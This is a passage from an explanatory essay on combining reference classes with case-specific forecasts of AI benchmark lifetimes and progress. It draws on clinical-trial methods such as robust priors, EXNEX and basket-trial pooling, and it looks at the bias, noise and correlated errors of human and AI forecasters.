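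The model can make this prediction without any past expert-written software benchmarks, but only by assuming that expert writing adds the same number of months to every type of benchmark. That assumption could be false, because AI developers can train directly on tasks that a computer can check, and careful question-writing might not slow them down much on these tasks. A forecaster with enough data can add a separate effect for each combination of features and shrink these effects towards zero, so that they matter only where past cases support them.

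Time can be another crossed grouping, because benchmarks from different years may not be exchangeable if the pace of AI progress has changed. The break in the trend of Epoch AI's capability index suggests that it has.

### Testing a grouping

A forecaster can test a grouping by fitting the model to some past cases and predicting others. The hospital study shows why one overall score is not enough. Adding patient numbers to the model made the outcomes observed in the test period about 900 billion times as probable, which is overwhelming evidence that patient numbers matter. But the test covered more than 50,000 patients, so the average improvement per patient was less than 0.1%. Average accuracy alone would hardly have revealed that the original model was off by five percentage points for small hospitals.

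The more useful check is to sort the held-out cases by a feature the model doesn't use, such as release year or subject, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each group. This takes fewer cases than checking predictions one at a time. If predictions of benchmark lifetimes typically miss by 6 months, the average error in a group of nine independent cases has a standard error of 2 months, so a bias of 5 months would probably be visible. With four cases, the standard error is 3 months, and the same bias could easily be chance.

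Two forecasters who group past cases differently should look first at the cases where their predictions differ most. If one model's predictions for a set of benchmarks average ten months longer than the other's, at least one model must be wrong by five months or more on average for that set. With enough outcomes, the forecasters can tell which.

These checks can mislead a forecaster who tries too many features. Of twenty irrelevant features, about one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. The forecaster therefore needs to confirm any feature found this way on cases not used to find it, which is easy with hundreds of thousands of patients but hard with twenty benchmarks.

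The held-out cases should also resemble the real forecasting task. Predicting one software benchmark from ten others tests the model on a familiar type of benchmark. A forecast for a new kind of AI capability requires a harder test, in which the forecaster leaves out all benchmarks of one type and predicts them from the remaining types. The errors in this test show how far off the model can be when the nearest past cases come from a different field.

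## Letting a case depart from its group: methods from medicine

Even a carefully chosen group can fail to fit a new case. In the invented example, past software benchmarks lasted 14 months on average, with a between-case spread τ of 5 months, and the forecaster's typical error σ was 8 months. Suppose the forecaster predicts that a new software benchmark will last 45 months instead of 12. The weight on the forecast is still 0.28, so the pooled estimate is 22.7 months, with a standard deviation of 4.2 months.

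As with the earlier forecast of 84 months, the weighted average falls between two more likely answers. Either this benchmark is unlike the others and will last about 45 months, or the forecast is badly wrong and the benchmark will last about 14 months.

Statisticians who design clinical trials face similar conflicts. In a randomized trial, some patients get the new treatment, while a control group gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Earlier trials have often recorded how similar control patients did. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) points out that using those records allows a smaller control group, which makes the trial shorter and more ethical. But patients and medical care change over time, and if the old control patients did worse than today's would, a useless drug can look effective.

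### How much an old trial is worth

The power prior is the simplest way to discount old data. The analyst chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the old data to that power:

posterior(θ) ∝ likelihood(new data | θ) × likelihood(old data | θ)ᵃ × initial prior(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the share of control patients who recover. The value of a ranges from 0, which discards the old data, to 1, which counts each old patient as much as a new one. Suppose 60 of 200 control patients recovered in an old trial (30%) and 20 of 50 in the new one (40%). If a is 0.25, the old trial counts as 15 recoveries among 50 patients. Ignoring the initial prior, the combined estimate is 35 in 100, or 35%, compared with 32% under full pooling.

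A hierarchical model shows what a should be. If v is the squared standard error of the old trial's result and τ is the spread of true recovery rates between trials, then:

a = v / (v + 2τ²)

The 2 appears because both the old trial and the new one can differ from the average trial. The old trial's standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If true rates vary between trials with a standard deviation of 5 points, a is 0.17 and the 200 old patients are worth about 35 new ones. Enlarging the old trial to 20,000 patients would raise that only to 42, because extra patients in the old trial give no information about how far the new trial differs from it.

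The meta-analytic-predictive prior, which Neuenschwander and colleagues described in 2010, uses several old trials to estimate this discount. The analyst fits a hierarchical model to the old control groups and uses it to predict the true value in one more trial. The analyst then takes that prediction, including its uncertainty, as the prior for the new control group and updates it with the new patients' results. The same steps work for benchmarks. If the mean of 14 months and the spread of 5 come from only five past benchmarks, the 95% range for a sixth extends about 15 months either side of the mean. It would extend 10 months if both numbers were known exactly.

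Neither prior deals fully with the 45-month forecast. The power prior gives the old data the same weight however much the new data differ from them. The meta-analytic-predictive prior allows for ordinary differences between trials, but it assumes the new trial comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Adding a chance that the case is different

Schmidli and colleagues published a robust version of the meta-analytic-predictive prior in 2014. It mixes the group's distribution with a vague prior, which is so wide that the new data almost entirely determine the estimate when it is used alone. The analyst chooses how much weight each part gets. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets these weights as the probability that each source of information applies to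 the new trial.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the benchmark's lifetime comes from the group's distribution, with a mean of 14 months and a spread of 5 months, and a 20% chance that it comes from a vague prior with the same mean and a spread of 40 months. The calculation has four steps.

1. Pool the forecast with each prior separately. The group gives 22.7 months. Under the vague prior, the weight on the forecast is 1,600 / (1,600 + 64), or 0.96, which gives 43.8 months.
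2. Calculate how probable a forecast of 45 months was under each prior. If the benchmark belongs to the group, forecasts have a standard deviation of √(25 + 64), or 9.4 months, so 45 is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean. The height of the bell curve there is 0.00019. Under the vague prior, the standard deviation is √(1,600 + 64), or 40.8 months, and the height is 0.0073, about 38 times as great.
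3. Update the 20%. The odds that the benchmark departs from the group were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 38 gives odds of 9.6, which is a probability of 90.5%.
4. Average the two pooled estimates using the new probabilities: 0.905 × 43.8 + 0.095 × 22.7 ≈ 41.8 months.

The estimate has risen from about 23 months to about 42, and its standard deviation from 4.2 to 9.8. The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts.

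| Forecast, months | Plain pooled estimate | Updated chance that the case departs | Robust estimate | Robust standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.4 | 6% | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 18.5 | 18% | 20.5 | 6.6 |
| 37 | 20.5 | 49% | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 45 | 22.7 | 91% | 41.8 | 9.8 |

When the forecast agrees with the group, the robust prior changes almost nothing. The difficult forecasts are those in the middle. Raising the forecast from 37 months to 45 raises the estimate by nearly 14 months, because the benchmark goes from possibly unusual to almost certainly unusual. At 37 months, the average of 28 is a poor summary because it falls between two separate possibilities, one near 20 months and the other near 36, and a forecaster should report both.

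### The 20% is a judgement

The 20% chance of departure is an input to the calculation. With the same forecast of 45 months, a 1% chance gives an estimate of 29 months, a 5% chance gives 37, and a 50% chance gives 43. The estimate therefore changes little once the chance is above about 10%, but a forecaster who thinks departures are very rare will get a much lower one.

The spread of the vague prior is also a judgement, and widening it can unexpectedly move the estimate closer to the group. Someone who wanted to assume as little as possible might choose a spread of 1,000 months instead of 40, which lowers the estimate to 30 months. A prior this wide covers so many possible lifetimes that it gives very little probability to any one of them, including 45 months, so the group looks like a better explanation by comparison. Trial statisticians have to choose these settings too, and *Information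 borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) is about how to do it.

Past cases provide only a little evidence about the chance of departure. If two of ten earlier benchmarks had lifetimes far outside their group's usual range, a forecaster who started with no view about the rate of such departures would be 95% sure that it was between 6% and 52%.

One way to manage this is to work out how large the chance must be to change a decision. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach, called a tipping-point analysis, to consider whether a treatment works in one subgroup, such as children, when most of the evidence comes from other patients. The analyst finds how much prior weight the other patients' results would need for the trial to establish a benefit in the subgroup. Doctors and regulators can then discuss whether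 that much weight is reasonable.

Suppose a company needs to know whether the benchmark will probably last more than three years. The answer changes from no to yes when the prior chance of departure rises above about 4%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% would therefore make the same decision, and they need to debate the number only with people who think departures are very rare.

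The robust prior also assumes that the conflict arises because the benchmark is unusual for its group, not because the forecaster is wrong. Suppose instead that the benchmark certainly belongs to its group, but there is a 20% chance that the forecaster has misunderstood it and has a typical error of 40 months instead of 8. With the same group record and the same forecast, the same kind of calculation then gives about 15 months instead of 42. To choose between these answers, the forecaster needs a reason for the 45-month forecast that others can check, such as a feature of the benchmark that made earlier tests last unusually long.

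### Letting any case leave the group

The robust prior protects the new case from a group that may not suit it, but an unusual past case can also distort the group. Suppose five software benchmarks lasted 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 months, with a mean of 14 and a spread of about 5. Adding a sixth that lasted 60 months raises the mean to 22 and the spread to 19. If a new forecast is typically off by 8 months, its weight rises from about 0.3 to 0.85, so one exceptional benchmark almost stops the model from pooling the others.

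In 2016 Neuenschwander and colleagues published a model that lets every case be either exchangeable with the others or not. Its short name is EXNEX. For case k, with true value θₖ:

- with probability πₖ, θₖ comes from the shared distribution, with mean μ and spread τ
- with probability 1 − πₖ, θₖ comes from a separate prior for that case alone

The model estimates the group's mean μ and spread τ together with each case's probability of belonging to the group. It would probably place a benchmark that lasted 60 months outside the group, so that benchmark would have little influence on μ and τ, and the model could still pool the other five.

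The analyst has to choose πₖ before seeing the results. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* notes that analysts rarely have strong prior information about it and passes on a suggestion to use 0.5 for every case. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) tried two values, 50% and 90%, and compared them with a model that treated all the trials as exchangeable. For benchmarks, 0.5 is a strong assumption, though easy to defend as neutral, because it means expecting half of them not to resemble their group.

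Statisticians have not agreed on a single method for letting a case depart from its group. The review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) cites about a dozen papers on priors that allow this, including priors that adjust for patients' characteristics or change the weight given to the old results according to how similar they are to the new ones.

### Cancer trials with several tumour types

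Basket trials are the hardest test of these methods. They give one drug to patients who share a genetic alteration but have cancers in different organs. Each type of cancer may have only 20 or 30 patients, so the case for pooling is strong. But cancers with the same alteration can respond differently to the same drug. Vemurafenib, which targets mutations in the BRAF gene, works against melanoma but not colorectal cancer. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) gives another example, the MyPathway study, in which response rates to a pair of drugs differed greatly between tumour types with the same alteration.

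In 2013 Berry and colleagues proposed analysing such trials with a hierarchical model that estimates τ from the results. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, tested such models in simulations and found that they did not work well, because the results of a typical trial contained too little information to determine whether pooling was appropriate. Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, explain that the number of tumour types, not the number of patients, limits how well τ can be estimated. Four types are even fewer than the eight schools in the coaching study.

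Chu and Yuan measured the consequences by simulating 5,000 trials in each of 33 situations. Each trial had four tumour types with up to 30 patients each. The drug was worthless for a type if only 20% of patients responded and promising if 35% did. They set each method's threshold so that, if the drug worked for none of the types, each type would have a 10% chance of wrongly passing.

Pooling increased the chance of detecting a drug that worked in every type. When 35% of patients responded in each of the four types, separate analyses detected the effect in each type about 72% of the time, while the hierarchical model detected it 97% of the time. The table shows the results for types in which the drug did not work when it worked in others. The two hierarchical columns differ only in the prior for τ.

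| Where the drug worked | Separate analyses | Hierarchical, inverse-gamma prior | Hierarchical, half-normal prior | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type (35% respond) | 10% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Two types (45% respond) | 10% | 40% | 33% | 11% |
| Three types (45% respond) | 10% | 55% | 49% | 12% |
| Three types (30% respond) | 10% | 52% | 36% | 20% |

*False-positive rate for each tumour type in which the drug did not work*

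When the drug worked for three types but not the fourth, the hierarchical model led to approval for the fourth about half the time. When the drug worked for only one type, the hierarchical model detected the effect 57% of the time, compared with 72% for separate analyses.

Some of this damage comes from the prior. *Variance prior specification for a basket trial design using Bayesian hierarchical modeling* (2018) found that many common inverse-gamma priors make the model pool regardless of the results, and recommended a uniform or half-t prior on τ instead. This matches Gelman's advice from the eight schools example. But in Chu and Yuan's simulations, the half-normal prior reduced the worst false-positive rate only from 55% to 49%.

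Knowing τ exactly would not solve the problem either. When the drug works for two of the four types, the true response rates are 20% and 45%, with nothing between them. On the model's log-odds scale, their variance is about 0.35, while the sampling variance for 30 patients at a 20% response rate is about 0.21. The usual formula would therefore move the estimate for a type with no benefit more than a third of the way to the middle. Pitchers caused the same difficulty in the baseball data. Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, likewise says that the risk is greatest when a treatment works well for several diseases and not at all for several others. Models that sort the diseases into clusters can help, but he warns that small trials may not contain enough information to find them.

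The last column of the table shows Chu and Yuan's remedy. They do not estimate τ. They calculate a standard measure of how much the response rates differ, T, and set τ² by a formula fixed before the trial:

τ² = exp(a + b × log T)

They choose a and b by simulation, so that the model pools strongly when the drug works everywhere and hardly at all when it works only for some types. In their trial b was 6.83, so doubling T multiplies τ² by more than 100, and the formula acts almost like a switch between strong pooling and very little. It kept false positives close to 10% in most situations but gave up much of the benefit of pooling. When the drug worked for all four types, the chance of detecting the effect was about 81%, compared with 97% for the ordinary hierarchical model.

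The calibrated method also did worse when the types differed moderately. When the response rate was 30% in three types and 20% in the fourth, its false-positive rate was 20%, because the types were not different enough for it to stop pooling them.

Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how often drugs work for only some types. Suppose half of all drugs work for every type and half for none. By a rough calculation from Chu and Yuan's results, about 12% of the positive findings from separate analyses are then false, compared with 9% from the hierarchical model. If instead a third of drugs work for all four types, a third for none and a third for two, the share is about 11% for separate analyses and 17% for the hierarchical model. Deciding whether to pool therefore requires a base rate for how often drugs work for only some types, which comes from the history of similar drugs and not from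 the trial.

Freidlin and Korn say that simple pooling may still be useful when there is a strong scientific reason to expect the same effect in every subgroup. Similarly, a forecaster with four kinds of AI benchmark has to justify pooling them mainly with knowledge of how the benchmarks work.

### More than 20,000 trials as a reference class

The prospects are much better when the reference class is very large. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main results of 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane database, a collection of reviews of medical research. They used these results to shrink the result of any new trial.

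Trials of painkillers and of heart drugs measure different things, so van Zwet and colleagues put them on one scale by dividing each trial's estimated effect by its standard error, which gives a z-value. If the errors are normal and average zero, a z-value equals the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, plus noise with a variance of 1. Subtracting 1 from the variance of the z-values therefore gives the variance of the true ratios, just as subtracting σ² gave τ² for the baseball players.

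A single bell curve did not fit, so van Zwet and colleagues used a mixture of four, all centred on zero. The narrowest describes 32% of trials, in which the true effect is typically smaller than the standard error. The widest describes 7%, in which the true effect is typically more than five times the standard error. Like the robust prior, this mixture shrinks ordinary results heavily and lets exceptional ones depart from the group. But they estimated the 7% from thousands of trials, whereas the 20% in the benchmark example was a guess.

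Their mixture implies that we should shrink an estimate with a z-value of 1.96, which is just significant at the 5% level, to about 63% of its size. If a trial with that z-value finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, the better estimate is about 6. An estimate with a z-value of 4 should shrink to about 81% of its size, and one with a z-value of 6 to about 90%.

Most trials are weak, so their estimates need a lot of shrinkage. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect of its treatment. Researchers usually plan for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter to patients, but many treatments have a smaller effect. A weak trial usually reaches significance by luck, with an estimate that is too large. Just-significant results typically exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 1.7, and for significant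 results the usual 95% intervals contain the true effect much less than 95% of the time. Shrinkage removes most of the exaggeration and gives intervals that contain the true effect as often as they should.

With so many trials, the uncertainty about the prior is negligible, but it is less clear that a new trial belongs with the others. Van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to reject the idea that it is exchangeable with tens of thousands of past trials, and others to complain that such a broad average ignores what doctors know about the drug. They offer their method as an addition to other analyses. They suggest treating the resulting probability of success as a lower bound if there is good reason to be more optimistic about a drug than about the average treatment, and as an upper bound if there is reason to be more pessimistic.

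The method also assumes that each trial's estimate is unbiased, so it corrects for chance but not for flaws in how a trial was run. Forecasters of AI milestones have too few cases to use the method, since their reference classes contain tens at most, but they can still set bounds. A forecaster with a solid reason to think that a benchmark will outlast its group can treat the group's probability of lasting three years as a minimum for that benchmark, without saying exactly how exceptional it is.

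### What the US regulator asks of borrowed information

The FDA published its draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it covers the main decisions a company has to defend when it wants old data to count towards a drug's approval. The agency has already accepted such analyses. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial.

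Under the guidance, companies should review all relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug may not work, and explain why they left any source out. They should choose the sources and the method in advance, if possible before they know the results of the trials they want to borrow from. They also have to show that the old data are relevant, which depends on whether the patients, treatments and measurements were similar, how recent the data are and whether medical care has changed since.

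Companies should then justify how much they discount the old data. The guidance gives the example of trials in children, where adult results counted in full would often be enough to meet the usual standard for success before any child had taken the drug, and could overwhelm the children's own results. The FDA therefore often prefers a prior centred on the benefit seen in adults but with a wider spread. It notes that mixture priors borrow less from the old data when the new results conflict with it, and says the main difficulty is choosing the weights.

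Companies should report how many patients' worth of data the prior represents, simulate what would happen if the old and new data conflicted, and repeat the analysis with different amounts of borrowing. The simulations should include a case in which the drug has no effect. However, the guidance advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows, because that rate applies only when the drug does not work, and a company that borrows favourable results assumes that it probably does.

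The FDA is more cautious about pooling in basket trials. In its revised mid-2026 draft on trials of several drugs or diseases, the agency says that separate analyses may be best in many basket trials because they minimise bias. It says companies that want to pool should give scientific reasons to expect similar effects, and should report false-positive rates for scenarios where the drug works for only some of the diseases.

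A forecaster can follow most of this advice with little effort. Before making a case-specific forecast, they can write down the group, the chance that the new case departs from it and the spread of the vague prior, with reasons for each. The order matters because someone who chooses the chance of departure after seeing the forecast of 45 months can get any answer from 23 months to 44.

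## Treating a forecaster's judgement as data

The benchmark examples have mostly assumed that the forecaster's typical error, σ, is 8 months. Someone has to measure that number by comparing the forecaster's past predictions with what happened. The simplest model for doing so is:

forecast = truth + bias + noise

A forecaster's bias is their average error, and noise is the part of the error that varies unpredictably from one forecast to the next. Before pooling, an analyst subtracts the bias from the forecast and uses the standard deviation of the noise as σ.

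### Estimating bias and noise from a track record

A short forecasting record provides little information, as a survey of AI progress in 2025 shows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results. Four of the survey's benchmarks use percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
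| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

If we treat the median as a single forecaster, its errors average −6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 12 points. With only four results, the 95% interval for the bias runs from 26 points too low to 13 points too high. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the four errors are independent, and one unusually good year for AI would push them all in the same direction.

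Partial pooling can make better use of a short record by using other forecasters' records too. Suppose someone's last four predictions of benchmark lifetimes were 6 months too short on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months, so the standard error of that average is 4 months. Suppose forecasters in general are 2 months too short, and their biases have a standard deviation of 3 months. The weight on this person's own record is 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36, so the estimated bias is 2 + 0.36 × 4, or 3.4 months. The analyst corrects the forecast of 12 months to 15.4. Uncertainty about the bias raises σ slightly, to 8.4 months, and pooling with the group mean of 24 gives 19.0 months, compared with 16.7 without the correction.

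The analyst can pool the noise across forecasters in the same way. The analyst can also group by question type, crossed with forecaster, since the same person may be too cautious about benchmarks and too bold about how fast companies adopt AI.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events need a slightly different model, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether 30% was a good forecast. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use forecasts of many events to separate the three components in the title. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which has a base rate of 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and this variation is information. If the forecaster instead sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first, the forecasts vary just as much, but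 the variation is all noise.

In a third version, the forecaster sees two tosses, only one of which counts, and says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. By the paper's figures, a third of the variance in these forecasts is useful information and the rest is noise. The best correction keeps a third of each forecast's distance from the base rate, which turns 100% into 50% and 0% into 17%, the true chances in the two cases. This weight of a third is again the useful variance divided by the total, as in Kelley's formula.

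Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. They treated forecasters in the same group as exchangeable and gave each group one value for bias, one for information and one for noise. Training, teamwork and the selection of talented people all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. A formula that always weights its inputs the same way removes one source of noise, the forecaster's changing sense of how much weight each input deserves.

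### Bordley's proposal

The case-specific forecast can also come from a statistical model. In *Reference Class Forecasting*, Bordley (2014) responded to claims that reference classes were a superior alternative to such models by proposing to use both. The reference class supplies the prior, and the model's forecast is the evidence that updates it. The analyst specifies a likelihood, which is the probability of the model's forecast given each possible true value. If the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, the result is the usual weighted average.

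Bordley used this method to estimate the healthcare costs of an employee benefit fund. The combined forecast had lower variance and lower error than either the model or the reference class alone. The lower variance is expected, because adding precisions in the normal model always reduces it. The lower error is evidence for the method, but it comes from one application. In *Estimating Predictive Probability of Success*, Comfort (2024) similarly restates Kahneman and Tversky's correction as Bayesian inference, for outcomes such as whether a clinical trial succeeds.

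Bordley's approach suits AI forecasting because the base rate and the case-specific forecast are easy to record separately. Earlier robot benchmarks would supply the prior for RoboDojo, and an extrapolation of its scores would supply the evidence. But the method gives the wrong answer if the forecast already uses the reference class. For example, an extrapolation whose curve comes from the earlier benchmarks already contains some of the base rate, so pooling would count that part twice.

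### Counting the base rate twice

Human forecasters often cause this problem because good ones look up the base rate first. Suppose the forecaster in the original example privately adjusts 12 months to 16.7 and reports only the adjusted figure. An analyst who mistakes it for a raw forecast and gives it a weight of 0.61 will get 19.5 months.

Remeasuring the forecaster's error does not fix this. The adjusted forecasts have a typical error of 6.2 months, for which the formula gives a weight of 0.72 and an estimate of 18.7 months. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to how unusual a case is, but adjusted forecasts are systematically too long for short-lived benchmarks and too short for long-lived ones.

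An analyst also cannot detect the adjustment from the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues show that forecasters who know their own bias and noise, and correct for both, produce the same pattern of forecasts as unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information. To estimate their model, they had to assume that forecasters were unaware of their own bias and noise.

AI forecasters can have the same habit. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for people and bots, tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, shows the AI forecasters the current market price on some questions. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Anyone who averaged those forecasts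 with the market price would count the market twice.

One remedy is to ask the forecaster for an estimate based only on the details of the case, before they look up any past cases, and leave the pooling to the analyst. This works best with people who don't know the base rate. A superforecaster who has spent years starting from base rates may be unable to say what they would have thought without one.

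The other remedy is to estimate the weight by regression on past forecasts:

outcome − group mean = a + b × (forecast − group mean) + remainder

Here a corrects for bias, and b is the weight to put on the next forecast. In the example, b is about 0.61 for raw estimates and 1 for correctly shrunk ones.

The regression needs a fair amount of data. With ten past forecasts, the 95% interval for a raw forecaster's b runs from about 0.2 to 1.0, so the analyst could not tell whether the forecaster needed any shrinkage. With forty, the interval narrows to between 0.45 and 0.77. Few people have forty resolved forecasts about AI benchmarks, so the analyst would also have to pool b across forecasters, starting a newcomer at the group's average.

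### Several forecasters with the same information

If two forecasters independently predict 12 months, each with a typical error of 8, their average has a squared error of 32 instead of 64. Its weight rises to 0.76 and the pooled estimate falls from 16.7 months to 14.9. But forecasters who read the same news and the same papers make many of the same mistakes. If n forecasters have the same σ and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the squared error of their average is:

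σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Adding more forecasters does not shrink the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of forecasters provide only as much information as five independent ones.

AI models may be worth much less than that. Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 questions that had already resolved, and reported the results in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. With that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. If the two forecasts of 12 months came from models like these, the second would move the pooled estimate only from 16.7 months to 16.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and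 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove this shared bias.

Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but 0.77 probably exaggerates how many avoidable mistakes the models share. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both say 30% will both be 70 points off if the event happens, even if 30% was the right probability. Some of the correlation therefore reflects luck that no forecaster could have predicted. These models are also well behind current ones.

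Correlated errors are a reason to trust a group less, but differences in forecasters' information can justify pushing their average further from the base rate. Suppose the base rate for an AI company meeting a certain kind of deadline is 20%. One forecaster learns a fact that is four times as likely if the company will meet the deadline as if it won't, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. A second forecaster independently learns a different fact of equal strength and also says 50%. Their average is 50%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by four twice, giving 4:1, or 80%. If both forecasters had learned the same fact, 50% would be right.

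Forecasters call this correction extremizing. It reverses a kind of double counting, because each forecast already includes the base rate, so averaging them gives the base rate too much weight and the combined evidence too little. If the two independent benchmark forecasters had each privately shrunk 12 months to 16.7, their average would also be 16.7, but the right answer would be 14.9, which is further from the base rate than either forecast.

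Satopää, Jensen and colleagues point out in *Partial Information Framework* that a weighted average is never the best way to combine different forecasts if each forecaster has used their information correctly. They instead model how much information each forecaster has and how much of it overlaps. Two people who each know 60% of what there is to know, for example, must have at least 20% in common. This method beat methods that treat disagreement as measurement error, both on forecasts of political events and on students' guesses of people's weights from photographs.

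How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is hard to know in advance. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that, under one assumption about this overlap, no method can do substantially better than averaging if only the forecasts are known, but extremizing does if the shared prior is known as well. Forecasters often don't record their prior, however. When Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested a Bayesian method of this kind on Tetlock's tournaments in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, they had to use a prior of 50% for every question because participants had not routinely reported one. They also found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods also make better use of scattered information. An analyst with a long enough record can run the regression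 on the group's average forecast, then shrink it if b is below 1 or extremize it if b is above 1.

Adding more forecasters can also make a group's forecasts worse. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten leading bots did slightly better than the best bot alone, but teams of thirty or more did clearly worse. The extra bots were weaker, and the teams' medians and averages gave them the same weight as the best bots.

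### How forecasters have done on AI questions

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. However, the forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. These biases cancelled out, so an analyst who estimated a single bias for all the questions would have found nothing to correct.

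Prediction markets may have similar hidden problems. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved market contracts and found that, despite systematic biases, events happened about as often as their prices implied. A forecaster who relies on a well-calibrated source still needs to check its record on the relevant type of question.

The forecasters in Prieto's analysis also did only slightly better than someone who spread their probability evenly over the allowed range. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after, so the results are more useful as history than as a guide to current forecasters.

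Later forecasts have often underestimated benchmark progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. The institute highlights four questions about AI benchmarks, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of that at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so a superforecaster's general record would have been a poor guide to how much weight to give their AI forecasts.

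Rapid progress in language models lay behind all four surprises, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The bias may also be shrinking. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, were almost exactly right. But most respondents to that survey expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040, so they may never have had the superforecasters' bias.

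Bias can also change direction. In Prieto's data, forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, if anything. But the 2025 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A correction based on the earlier tournament would have lowered that forecast and made it worse.

*AI 2027*, a more detailed forecast published in April 2025, did better on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue rate would reach $18 billion, and the rate reached about $20 billion. The result is less clear for the length of coding task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that length grew at 66% of the pace on the forecast's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace on a corrected version. A fair track record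 should use the original graph, which is the one readers saw at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's forecast therefore has a standard deviation only about 70% as large as the whole panel's, so a reader who consults a single expert will get a range that is too narrow.

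The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's AI agents had solved one, on the equations of fluid flow. A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with many different probabilities for 2026, so this early result doesn't show how wrong the experts were. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has since answered one of its original questions again. Repeated answers can help to estimate the noise in forecasts before any outcome is known, though some of the changes will be due to AI news in between.

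AI systems have become much better forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions about many topics besides AI. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar convergence on another set of questions. An analyst who set σ for AI forecasters from their 2025 results would now give them far too little weight.

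### Formal rules against judgement

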